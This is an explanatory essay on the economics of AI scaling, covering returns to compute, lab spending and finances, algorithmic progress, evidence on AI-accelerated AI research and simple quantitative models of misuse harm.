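A lab can train a model once and run any number of copies of it, while a person who learns a skill can use it in only one place at a time. Epoch AI argues that this gives AI increasing returns to scale. It models output as f(T, I), where T is training compute and I is the compute used to run the model, and makes two assumptions.

The first is that twice as many copies do twice as much work, so f(T, I) = g(T)·I for some function g. The second is that training compute can replace running compute. Cutting training compute by a factor of x leaves output unchanged if running compute rises by a factor of x^c:

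f(T, I) = f(T/x, I·x^c)

Setting x equal to T turns the right-hand side into f(1, I·T^c). By the first assumption, that equals g(1)·I·T^c, so

f(T, I) ∝ I·T^c

If the lab multiplies both kinds of compute by ten, output rises by a factor of 10^(1 + c). Epoch AI estimates that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty, which would make the factor 100. The factor would be 32 if c were 0.5 and 14 if c were 0.15. The lab has increasing returns to scale for any c above zero, even though returns to training compute alone diminish whenever c is below 1. The pizzeria also had diminishing returns to cooks alone but not to scale.

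Labs can trade training compute for running compute, or the reverse, in several ways. Training a small model for longer raises training compute and lowers running compute, as does distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Labs can instead save training compute by using a weaker model and giving it more compute when it runs. The model can then reason at length before it answers, or attempt a problem many times while a checker picks the best answer.

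These methods usually work over a few orders of magnitude, beyond which more of one kind of compute no longer makes up for less of the other. Epoch AI shows that the result holds despite this limit, because the trade-off only has to work for ratios within a fixed range, and a lab that multiplies both kinds by ten leaves their ratio unchanged. The trade-off must still fail at some absolute scale, since otherwise a large enough lab could produce an original token with less than one arithmetic operation. Every product therefore has some level of training compute beyond which more training brings no meaningful improvement, and the increasing returns stop there.

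The first assumption can fail much earlier. A hundred copies do a hundred times the work of one only if the work divides into independent pieces and humans don't slow the copies down.

More output does not always mean more revenue, either. Epoch AI sets price effects aside, but a lab that sells 100 times as much will usually have to lower its price. Suppose a 1 percent price cut raises sales by e percent. Revenue then grows as output to the power 1 − 1/e, and its elasticity with respect to total compute is

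(1 + c)·(1 − 1/e)

With c = 1, this reaches 1 only if e is at least 2. Demirer and colleagues estimated that e was slightly above 1. With e = 1.1, a lab that used ten times the compute to produce 100 times the output would raise its revenue by only about 50 percent, and its customers would get most of the benefit. If e is much higher in the long run, as Zhang and Zhang expect, the lab could have increasing returns in revenue as well.

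According to the formula for output, a fixed amount of compute produces the most output when the fraction c/(1 + c) of it goes to training, which is half if c = 1 and two-thirds if c = 2.

Epoch AI takes the argument furthest, modeling an economy where AI systems make computer chips and all the chips go back into training and running AI. Each doubling of the stock of chips eventually doubles training compute, which multiplies the stock's growth rate by 2^c. Growth therefore becomes faster than exponential. The model assumes chips never wear out and output is proportional to the number of AI workers, and Epoch AI calls some of these assumptions unrealistic.

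### Hao and Merrill's profit-maximising lab

Hao and Merrill combine the cost of training, the cost of running and the response of customers in one model. Quality depends on whichever input is scarcer:

Q = min(a·N^α, b·D^β)

Here a and b measure how efficiently training turns parameters and text into quality. Extra parameters are useless without more text, and extra text is useless without more parameters. Hao and Merrill set α equal to β because the measured values are close. As a result, the lab always keeps text and parameters in a fixed ratio.

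Each user requires a minimum quality q, and the density of users at q follows a power law with parameter γ, proportional to q^(−(1 + γ)). Adding up the users from the lowest requirement, 1, to the model's quality, Q, gives the demand function f(Q) = (1 − Q^(−γ))/γ, or ln Q when γ is zero.

| γ | Which improvements win equally many users | f(2) | f(4) | f(8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none; later ones win ever fewer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
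| 0 | each doubling of quality | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| −1 | each equal step in quality | 1 | 3 | 7 |

The lab is a monopolist. It can sell t tokens at a price of ω·f(Q) − δt, where ω and δ are constants, so a better model raises the price at any volume and a higher volume lowers it. If h is the number of operations a dollar buys, a token costs 2N/h to produce and training costs 6ND/h. Profit is

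t·(ω·f(Q) − δt − 2N/h) − 6ND/h

The most profitable price is halfway between the running cost per unit and the price at which sales would drop to zero. If sales stop at $10 and each unit costs $2 to run, the lab charges $6 and earns $4 per unit. With δ = 1, it sells four units and makes $16 before paying for training. If a better model doubled the price at which sales stop to $20 and the running cost stayed the same, the lab would charge $11, sell nine units and make $81. Gross profit rises about fivefold because the lab sells more units and earns more on each.

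Hao and Merrill could not solve for the best budget exactly, so they derived upper limits on its growth. Cheaper compute always raises these limits, and does so fastest when γ is negative. They used growth rates that Epoch AI had published by May 2026, which were 37 percent a year for operations per dollar and threefold a year for algorithmic efficiency. With α = 0.3 and γ = 0, the budget can grow at most 4.11-fold a year. At γ = −1 they report a limit of 7.59, although their formula gives about 8.6.

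Training compute has grown fivefold a year. Hao and Merrill conclude that this growth is too fast if γ = 0, which they consider a reasonable default. It can be optimal only if γ is about −0.77 or lower, and they consider values that low possible but near the edge of the plausible range.

### Correcting the comparison

The comparison mixes two units. Hao and Merrill divide operations by operations per dollar, so their limits apply to spending in dollars, while Epoch AI's fivefold growth counts operations. Dividing 5 by 1.37, the yearly growth factor for operations per dollar, gives spending growth of about 3.65-fold a year. Epoch AI's direct estimate of growth in training costs is similar, at 3.5-fold a year. Both are below the limit of 4.11, so it no longer follows that labs spend too much at γ = 0. The break-even γ moves from −0.77 to about −0.62.

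However, spending that stays under these upper limits is not necessarily optimal, and the limits are loose. As γ approaches zero, the general formula gives a limit of 1.37 times a year, but the separate formula for γ = 0 gives 4.11. Hao and Merrill suspect that tighter limits exist.

The spending rule gives a more exact answer if running costs are small compared with the price. At γ = −1, gross profit grows as the square of quality. Since quality grows as N^0.3 and training compute as N², gross profit grows as compute to the power 0.3, so s = 0.3. Chips that improve by 37 percent then raise the best budget by only 14 percent. The yearly gain in algorithms triples the gross profit from a given amount of compute, which raises the best budget 4.8-fold. Together they raise the best budget about 5.5-fold a year, well above the actual growth of 3.65-fold.

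At γ = 0, gross profit grows only as the square of ln Q, and the best budget is proportional to ln Q. If the model's quality is 20 times the lowest level that any user requires, a year of progress in chips and algorithms raises the best budget by about 20 percent. Growth of 3.65 times a year is far too fast by that standard. The break-even γ is about −0.82. Hao and Merrill's conclusion therefore holds, although they drew it from a flawed comparison.

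This calculation, like theirs, assumes a market of constant size. At γ = 0, the actual growth in spending would be optimal if the number of customers at every level of required quality tripled each year. That is possible for a while for a new product that people are still discovering. We can also learn little about increasing returns from the model, because it assumes that γ is at least −1. To reach s = 1 with α = 0.3, γ would have to be about −3.3.

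Hao and Merrill also consider what would happen if chips stopped improving. Their limits drop to 3 times a year at γ = 0 and 4.66 times at γ = −1. Fivefold growth in compute would then require fivefold growth in spending, which exceeds both limits, so the mixed units make no difference in this case.

### When text runs out

Hao and Merrill's model gives a very different result for a lab that has used all the text it can get. The scarcer input sets the quality, so extra parameters add nothing and the best model size depends only on the amount of text. The best budget is proportional to D²/h. A 37 percent improvement in chips lowers it by 27 percent, because the lab should train the same model for less money. The supply of text would have to grow by 17 percent a year to keep the budget constant.

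Hoffmann's formula implies a softer limit, because a larger model still learns somewhat more from the same text. On the refit by Besiroglu's group, giving Chinchilla 16 times the parameters without adding text would cut its excess loss by 32 percent, compared with 39 percent from using the same compute on a balanced mix of parameters and text. Extra parameters alone could never cut it by more than 52 percent. A text shortage therefore reduces s gradually, and the best budget may keep growing for a time.

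Longterm Wiki cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text, which developers would exhaust between 2026 and 2032. At 20 tokens per parameter, training on all of it once would take about 2.7 × 10^28 operations. That is 54 times the roughly 5 × 10^26 used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run in Epoch AI's records. If compute grew five times a year, training runs would reach this limit in about two and a half years. Developers who train small models for longer would reach it sooner, because they use more text for the same compute. Repeating text, generating new text with models or moving compute into reinforcement learning would delay the limit.

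### Competition and falling prices

Hao and Merrill name monopoly as a key assumption, and competition could push spending in either direction. Competition raises spending when labs use better models to take customers from each other. Suppose two labs compete for a fixed revenue, and each lab's share rises with its model's quality to the power θ, as in Zhang and Zhang's model. With Hoffmann's exponents, share then depends on compute to the power 0.154θ. If the labs are equal, each lab's last dollar of spending brings in a dollar of revenue when each spends 0.154θ/4 of the total revenue, which is about 8 percent at θ = 2 and 38 percent at θ = 10. Both labs would be better off if they cut their budgets equally, because their shares would stay the same.

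Competition lowers spending when it reduces what a lab can charge. C* depends on the ratio B/p, the earning power of compute relative to its price. If the price of compute halves and competition also halves what a model of given quality earns, the best amount of compute stays the same and the best budget halves. Epoch AI took the fall in token prices between April 2023 and March 2025 as a sign of both greater efficiency and a more competitive market.

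Since cheaper rivals make rising training costs hard to recover, the forum post *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* suggests that labs might keep their best models private and use them in fields such as quantitative trading. A lab that did so would earn the value its model produces instead of the price customers agree to pay.

A provider can also increase its profit through how it sets prices. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin analyse a provider that can't tell how much each customer values its models. Under its most profitable contracts, the customer commits to a budget in advance and then spends it on tokens priced at marginal cost. Rival open-source models limit both how much compute the provider sells to each customer and how many customers it serves.

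### What the labs' accounts show

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). About $19 billion of the spending was on research and development (财联社, 2026, *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元*). With diminishing returns, a lab following the spending rule never spends more than a model is worth, so the $19 billion makes sense only as an investment in later revenue. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at more than $40 billion by August 2026. Research and development spending in 2025 was a little under half of that, but the later revenue also depended on OpenAI's spending in 2026.

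Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing show that compute cost the company $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and that less than a third of this went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). That is less than $3 billion, against revenue of $16.3 billion. Anthropic earns far more from running its models than it spends on the compute to run them, and whether it makes a profit depends largely on how much it chooses to spend on future models.

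That changed its results within a single quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives these figures from the amended filing, to which the ratios calculated by the investment research site Sacra add a rough figure for compute:

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
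| Revenue per dollar of compute | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Compute cost implied by the ratio | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Between the two quarters, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and compute costs by $4.3 billion, so each additional dollar of compute came with about $1.26 of additional revenue. The average of $1.72 makes the expansion look better than it was, just as average output per cook did in the pizzeria. Even $1.26 is not a true marginal return, because much of the new compute went into models that had not yet generated revenue, and some of the new revenue came from models Anthropic had trained earlier.

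The loss does not show that the extra compute was a mistake, either. Rijo reports that the loss included a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation programme, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Revenue was still 12 times higher than a year earlier, although Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, stresses the slowdown in growth.

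About half of the quarter's compute, $5 billion, came from short-term contracts, which cost Anthropic significantly more than its long-term ones. Under the spending rule, a lab compares the value of another unit of compute with its price, so a lab deciding whether to rent more chips at short notice should use the short-term price, not its average cost. The short-term price may stay high. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year while supply grows three- to fourfold, which could leave labs short of compute even as each chip becomes better value.

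Long-term contracts are cheaper but harder to get out of. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Spread evenly over two decades, that would be about $45 billion a year, not much more than the close to $40 billion a year it spends now, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The same report finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If most of the payments fall in the early years, Anthropic will need much higher revenue to meet them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers are free to leave, so a fall in demand would cut revenue but not these payments.

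Fixed costs also affect prices in a downturn. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Over a five-year life, the construction cost comes to $7.6 billion a year before interest. An owner with idle chips cannot get that money back, so it gains from any sale that covers the much smaller operating cost. If several labs had more capacity than their customers needed, each would have a reason to cut prices until they were too low to pay for the next data center.

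## Returns over time: better algorithms and AI that does AI research

A lab can lower its models' loss by buying more compute, which moves it along the existing curve, or by finding better algorithms, which shift the whole curve so that the same compute gives a lower loss. Most labs do both every year, so a chart of progress by date shows only the combined effect.

### Effective compute

Suppose a new training method reaches a given loss with a third of the operations that the old method needed. A lab that adopts it and keeps its budget gets the loss that the old method would have reached with three times the compute. Effective compute expresses such gains as if they were extra compute:

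effective compute = F·C

C is physical compute, and F is algorithmic efficiency relative to some starting year. The scaling law becomes

L − E = K·(F·C)^(−κ)

where K is a constant. The formula treats a threefold gain in efficiency as exactly as good as three times the compute, at any scale.

Epoch AI's estimates put the growth of training compute at fivefold a year and that of algorithmic efficiency at threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. With Hoffmann's exponents, three years of such growth look like this:

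| Year | Physical compute | Efficiency | Effective compute | Excess loss | Excess loss removed per added unit of physical compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 15 | 0.66 | 0.085 |
| 2 | 25 | 9 | 225 | 0.44 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 125 | 27 | 3,375 | 0.29 | 0.0015 |

The excess loss falls by a steady 34 percent every year, but the returns to physical compute diminish steeply. Even with better algorithms, each added unit of compute removes only about an eighth as much excess loss as a unit added the year before. If algorithms stopped improving, the same growth in compute would cut the excess loss by 22 percent a year.

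### How fast efficiency has to improve

Lu (2025), in *The Race to Efficiency*, calculated how long a lab with a constant supply of power would need to reach a lower loss. Lu measures efficiency as useful computation per unit of energy, so it includes better chips and lower-precision arithmetic as well as better algorithms. If efficiency doubles d times a year and the lab starts with one year's worth of compute, its total after t years has grown by the factor

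M = 1 + (2^(dt) − 1)/(d·ln 2)

The second term adds up the compute supplied since the start, which grows each year because the same energy buys more. The loss falls to M^(−κ) of its starting value. Lu sets κ at 0.048, close to Kaplan's figure, and aims for 68 percent of the starting loss, which takes about 3,000 times the starting compute. The formula gives these waiting times:

| Efficiency doublings per year | Years to reach the target |
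|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 0.5 (the pace of Moore's Law for transistors) | 20 |
| 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 |

These waiting times are long partly because κ is small. The calculation also leaves out the loss floor. In the 2026 paper on efficiency doublings, Lu applies the same formula to the excess loss, the part above that floor. With Hoffmann's exponents, cutting the excess loss to 68 percent takes only 12 times the compute. A lab with constant power would get there in 11 years with no efficiency gains, and in under five years if efficiency improved at the pace of Moore's Law.

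Lu concludes that repeated doublings of efficiency are "not optional" if scaling is to continue. The alternative is to spend more, which works only briefly. If efficiency did not improve, a lab that wanted to increase effective compute 15-fold each year would have to follow a $1 billion training run with one for $15 billion and then one for $225 billion. With flat spending, 37 percent annual growth in operations per dollar and a yearly tripling of algorithmic efficiency would increase effective compute about fourfold a year. The excess loss would then fall by about 20 percent a year instead of 34. Efficiency gains at recent rates could therefore sustain a little over half the current pace without larger budgets.

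The rate is hard to estimate. Lu converts two published estimates into doublings per year. The training compute needed for a fixed level of image recognition halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, which is 0.75 doublings a year. The cost of running a language model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years, which is about 4.1 doublings a year. Lu warns against comparing them directly, because the first measures training compute and the second measures the price of using a model.

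### What a time trend cannot reveal

METR's time horizons have recently doubled about every four months, which is 8-fold growth a year. Training compute grows 5-fold. If horizon is proportional to compute to the power s, then

s = ln 8 / ln 5 = 1.29

An exponent above 1 looks like increasing returns. But algorithms also improved during that year. Crediting them with a further threefold gain means that effective compute grew 15-fold:

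s = ln 8 / ln 15 = 0.77

Counting algorithmic progress lowers the exponent from 1.29 to 0.77, which means returns diminish. A lab that multiplied its compute by ten and changed nothing else would lengthen its model's horizon about sixfold, rather than about 20-fold. Returns diminish if algorithmic efficiency grows more than 1.6-fold a year, the rate at which effective compute grows 8-fold a year, as fast as the horizon. Epoch AI's estimate of threefold is well above that. It covers only the efficiency of pretraining, and horizons also depend heavily on post-training, so the true exponent may be lower still.

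More years of data would not settle the matter. Let u stand for the yearly growth in the logarithm of the horizon that comes from everything except compute. The trend then gives a single equation with two unknowns:

ln 8 = s·ln 5 + u

An s of 1.29 fits the data if only compute mattered. An s of 0.5 fits equally well if everything else lengthened horizons 3.6-fold a year, and so does an s of zero if everything else lengthened them 8-fold. As long as compute grows at a steady rate, each new data point gives the same equation, so more data can't separate the effect of compute from the effect of everything else. Separating them requires models from the same period that differ in compute, or a lab willing to train last year's algorithms at this year's scale.

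A change in the trend is almost as hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares how well several curves fit four measures of capability. Progress sped up on three of them (the Epoch index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score), and the curve that fit best gave reasoning models a separate trend, two to three times as steep as the one for earlier models. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that the best score on the Epoch index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. But labs began to use more compute at run time, more reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning within the same few months, so the timing cannot show which of these contributed. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and labs had not aimed their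 reinforcement learning at that kind of work.

Single models raise the same problem. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appeared to make about six months of progress in two, on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, lists four possible causes. The result could be a fluke, partly because Anthropic had been behind on the index. The training run could have been unusually large, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use. The model could have learned general skills for long tasks, or AI could have made Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd thought the first two most plausible. An unusually large run brings future capability forward, but a lab can't do one every two months.

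### Algorithms that work better at scale

Many innovations don't fit the separation of F and C used so far, because their benefit grows with the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Compared with a model that uses all of them, it might be 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25.

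A gain of this kind appears whenever the new method has a steeper scaling exponent than the old one. If the exponents are κ₂ and κ₁, the compute that the old method needs to match the new one grows as C^(κ₂/κ₁), so the efficiency gain grows as

C^(κ₂/κ₁ − 1)

In Davidson's example, the gain rises 3.6-fold while compute rises 100,000-fold. This requires an exponent only 11 percent larger, such as 0.171 instead of 0.154. A difference that small would be easy to miss in small experiments.

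Suppose a lab discovers the method when its largest runs use 10^22 operations and later scales up to 10^25. Along this curve, the gain grows from 1.8-fold to 4-fold. The idea alone accounts for the first 1.8-fold. The remaining factor of 2.2 required both the idea and a thousand times more compute, so any division of it between the two is arbitrary. The same problem affects the time-horizon calculation. Part of the threefold yearly gain in algorithms might not have occurred if compute had stayed fixed, and crediting that part to compute would move the exponent from 0.77 back towards 1.29.

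Experiments suggest that scale-dependent algorithms account for most of the measured progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) started from an earlier estimate that training efficiency had improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed well-known innovations from small models one at a time, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They then trained transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, and LSTMs, an older design, at several scales. The transformers had a steeper scaling exponent, so their advantage grew with scale. When the researchers extrapolated to large runs, the switch from LSTMs to transformers explained most of the 6,930-fold gain they could account for. A research group that can afford only small runs has therefore gained far less from a decade of new algorithms than a frontier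 lab has.

Scale dependence matters most to forecasts of what would happen if algorithms kept improving while the supply of chips stayed fixed. Davidson describes how a lab probably measures its yearly progress. It trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 operations, then uses the 2025 scaling curve to estimate how much compute the 2025 algorithms would have needed to match it. If they would have needed 10^26 operations, the gain is 3.3-fold. But the new algorithms benefited from a larger training run. To remove that advantage, the lab would train them with only the 10^25 operations it used in 2025. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

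These numbers are also invented, and Davidson's conclusion that the effect is small rests on a guess about how labs measure progress, though the logic is sound. A lab that compares each model with its immediate predecessor counts mixture-of-experts only once, in the year it adopts the method. After that, both models use it, and its growing benefit cancels out of the comparison. Comparing models every few months reduces the bias further, because compute has less time to grow. Estimates that span a decade, such as the 22,000-fold figure, remain subject to the bias. Davidson asks companies to publish the corrected comparison, which would show how large the effect is.

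### The research feedback loop

Researchers find better algorithms, and better algorithms make AI systems more capable of research. Whether this loop runs away depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. A simple version of the models that economists use is

growth rate of F = k·W·F^(−1/r)

F is algorithmic efficiency, W is research effort and k is a constant. The last factor makes each percentage gain harder than the one before, and the returns parameter r sets how much harder. To keep efficiency growing at a constant rate, research effort must grow as F^(1/r). Each doubling of efficiency therefore requires four times the effort if r = 0.5, but only 1.4 times if r = 2.

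Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Algorithms that are twice as efficient let those chips do twice as much research, so W grows in proportion to F, and

growth rate of F = k'·F^(1 − 1/r)

where k' is another constant. Growth accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. If the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, the next ones take this long:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
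|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

In the last row, the times shrink so quickly that their sum is finite, so the formula gives infinite efficiency after about three and a half years, which no real system can reach. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* attributes results like this to leaving out the generation time, which is how long a gain takes to go once around the loop. A lab has to train and test a new model before that model can help build the next. Growth can reach a vertical asymptote only if the generation time falls rapidly towards zero, but it can still be faster than exponential if the generation time doesn't fall that way.

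Davidson gives the usual way to estimate r, which follows from the formula when growth is steady:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

The difficulty is deciding what counts as an input. Suppose efficiency triples each year while a lab doubles its research staff and multiplies its compute for experiments by five:

| Inputs counted | Yearly growth in inputs | r |
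|---|---|---|
| Researchers only | 2 times | 1.58 |
| Researchers and compute, weighted equally | 3.2 times | 0.95 |
| Compute only | 5 times | 0.68 |

The same history implies an explosion in the first row and a fizzle in the other two. The numerator is no more certain than the denominator. Davidson has heard rumours of tenfold yearly gains, which would double every value of r in the table. The correction for scale dependence in his example would instead lower each value by about a quarter. Estimates of r from past growth also reflect the ideas that researchers have already found, and the remaining ones may be harder to find.

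### Evidence of a speed-up

Labs have asked their own researchers how much AI helps them. According to Todd, the median answer in Anthropic's surveys was that Claude Opus 4.6 doubled productivity, and the average answer for Mythos Preview was that it quadrupled productivity. He doubts these figures, partly because software engineers in an earlier METR study greatly overestimated how much AI sped them up. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates that the true gain for Mythos is closer to 1.6-fold. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it concluded that the staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the general difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

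METR's own investigation gives much stronger evidence. From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) described this as developing AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. That description is broader than the finding, because METR is unsure how these tasks relate to capability in the wider world.

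The main measurement comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The ratio also depends on how the index spaces its points, which is arbitrary.

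METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, one of the explanations Todd had favoured for Mythos, did not cause the acceleration. Its tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up. If so, Anthropic's pace would have risen about 1.2-fold without AI's help. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Models still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on their own, although researchers told METR of "signs of life".

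Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, which an analyst would need to calculate r.

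Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration, with two conditions (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In its stock market filing in early November, Anthropic stated only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that the catastrophic risks from them were low.

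Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work a month earlier. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also finds that AI is automating some components of research while humans remain involved. But *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) describes an interview, published by the Financial Times on 29 November, in which the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release.

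Both statements can be true. AI may contribute a great deal to each model while the overall rate of improvement stays the same, if progress would otherwise have slowed as ideas got harder to find. Kavukcuoglu also pointed to the pace of launches, but the four Gemini 4 models Google released in about five weeks offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, so their number is a poor measure of progress. A safety report based on measurements of the whole research process is better evidence on acceleration than an executive's remarks in an interview, though both come from the lab.

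### Can the speed-up feed itself?

A faster pace at one lab does not show that r is above 1. Research also requires experiments, which need chips. Todd estimates that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would speed up AI progress only 1.2-fold, because compute for experiments would not grow to match. METR's Thomas Kwa is more optimistic. In a July note (METR, 2026), he guessed that researchers would need to be about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace, though he added that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

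These guesses imply that the elasticity of progress with respect to researchers' productivity is about 0.39 for Todd and 0.55 for Kwa. If AI multiplied research labour while compute for experiments stayed fixed, research effort would grow as F^0.39 or F^0.55 instead of in proportion to F. Growth would then accelerate only if r exceeded 2.6 (Todd) or 1.8 (Kwa), and every estimate in the table is below both thresholds.

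Better algorithms can loosen this constraint by reducing the compute each experiment needs, so a lab can run more experiments on the same chips. They help least in the search for scale-dependent algorithms, whose benefits may not appear until the run is large. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns. But Anthropic's compute was growing rapidly throughout the period, so its experience can't show how quickly research would progress with a fixed number of chips. Anthropic also redacted METR's details on bottlenecks.

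In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues against a runaway loop, calculating that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On a scale where 1 means that each gain produces another of equal size, he estimates the current loop's strength at 0.1 to 0.2. At 0.2, each gain is a fifth as large as the one before, so the total comes to 1.25 times the original gain. Such a loop leaves research permanently faster, but further gains die out without new chips, money and people.

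Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmark tasks, that labs need exponentially more resources to keep up the pace, and that they may need better AI just to stop progress from slowing. He also saw no sign of acceleration. METR's later estimate contradicts this, at least for Anthropic, and Naam had acknowledged that he might be underestimating AI, as many forecasters have. The estimate doesn't refute his other arguments, because a lab whose inputs are all growing can double its pace while r is well below 1. Noah Smith, the economist who published Naam's essay on his blog, remained agnostic because the calculation depends on so many assumptions.

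Cotra draws the opposite lesson from METR's figures. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, within a year. We can't tell from one doubling of pace whether the next will take more or less time, and the two forecasts differ on that point. If Anthropic's pace doubled again in less time, without faster growth in compute or staff, that would be hard to reconcile with a feedback loop as weak as the one Naam describes.

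## From a scaling curve to a specific dangerous capability

Even an accurate forecast of general AI progress would not be enough to predict when somebody could use a model to shut down a hospital's computers or start an epidemic. Such harm also depends on how many people want to cause it, what they need besides a model, and how well others defend themselves.

### Harm as a production function

A production function can describe harm as well as pizza. For one kind of attack over one year,

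expected harm = people able and willing to try × attempts per person × chance of success × damage per success × share of successes that defenders fail to stop

Suppose 1,000 people make 10 attempts each, 2 percent of attempts would succeed if nobody intervened, and each success does $50,000 of damage. Expected harm is $1 million if defenders stop 90 percent of the attempts that would have succeeded, and $2 million if they stop 80 percent.

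*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter version of this formula. It multiplies the volume of attacks by the chance of success and the damage, once with AI and once without, and counts the difference as the harm AI adds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) splits volume into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes.

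When harm is the product of several factors, its elasticity is the sum of theirs. Suppose 1 percent more training compute raises the number of capable people by 0.4 percent, the number of attempts each makes by 0.3 percent and their success rate by 0.4 percent. Harm then rises by about 1.1 percent, so it has increasing returns even though each factor has diminishing returns. Nobody has measured these elasticities for a real attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has experts estimate how each factor changes with benchmark scores, then combines their estimates by simulation, so the accuracy of its results depends on the experts' judgement.

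### Why unreliable models can be dangerous

A model that fails most of the time is useless for many jobs but can still help an attacker. Suppose a success is worth G, a failure costs F and each attempt costs c. Using the model pays off when its success rate P satisfies

P > (F + c)/(G + F)

With G = $1,000 and c = $1, the lowest useful success rate depends on what failures cost:

| Use | Cost of a failure | Lowest useful success rate |
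|---|---|---|
| Professional work with expensive errors | $10,000 | 91% |
| Routine work with errors that are easy to repair | $100 | 9% |
| An attack with no penalty for failure | $0 | 0.1% |

When a model's success rate rises from 1 to 10 percent, it remains worthless for the professional work and becomes barely useful for the routine work, but the attacker gets ten times as many successes. A rise from 90 to 99 percent may transform the professional's business, but it gives the attacker only 10 percent more successes. Harm can therefore rise steeply while commercial value is still flat, then level off as commercial value starts to grow quickly.

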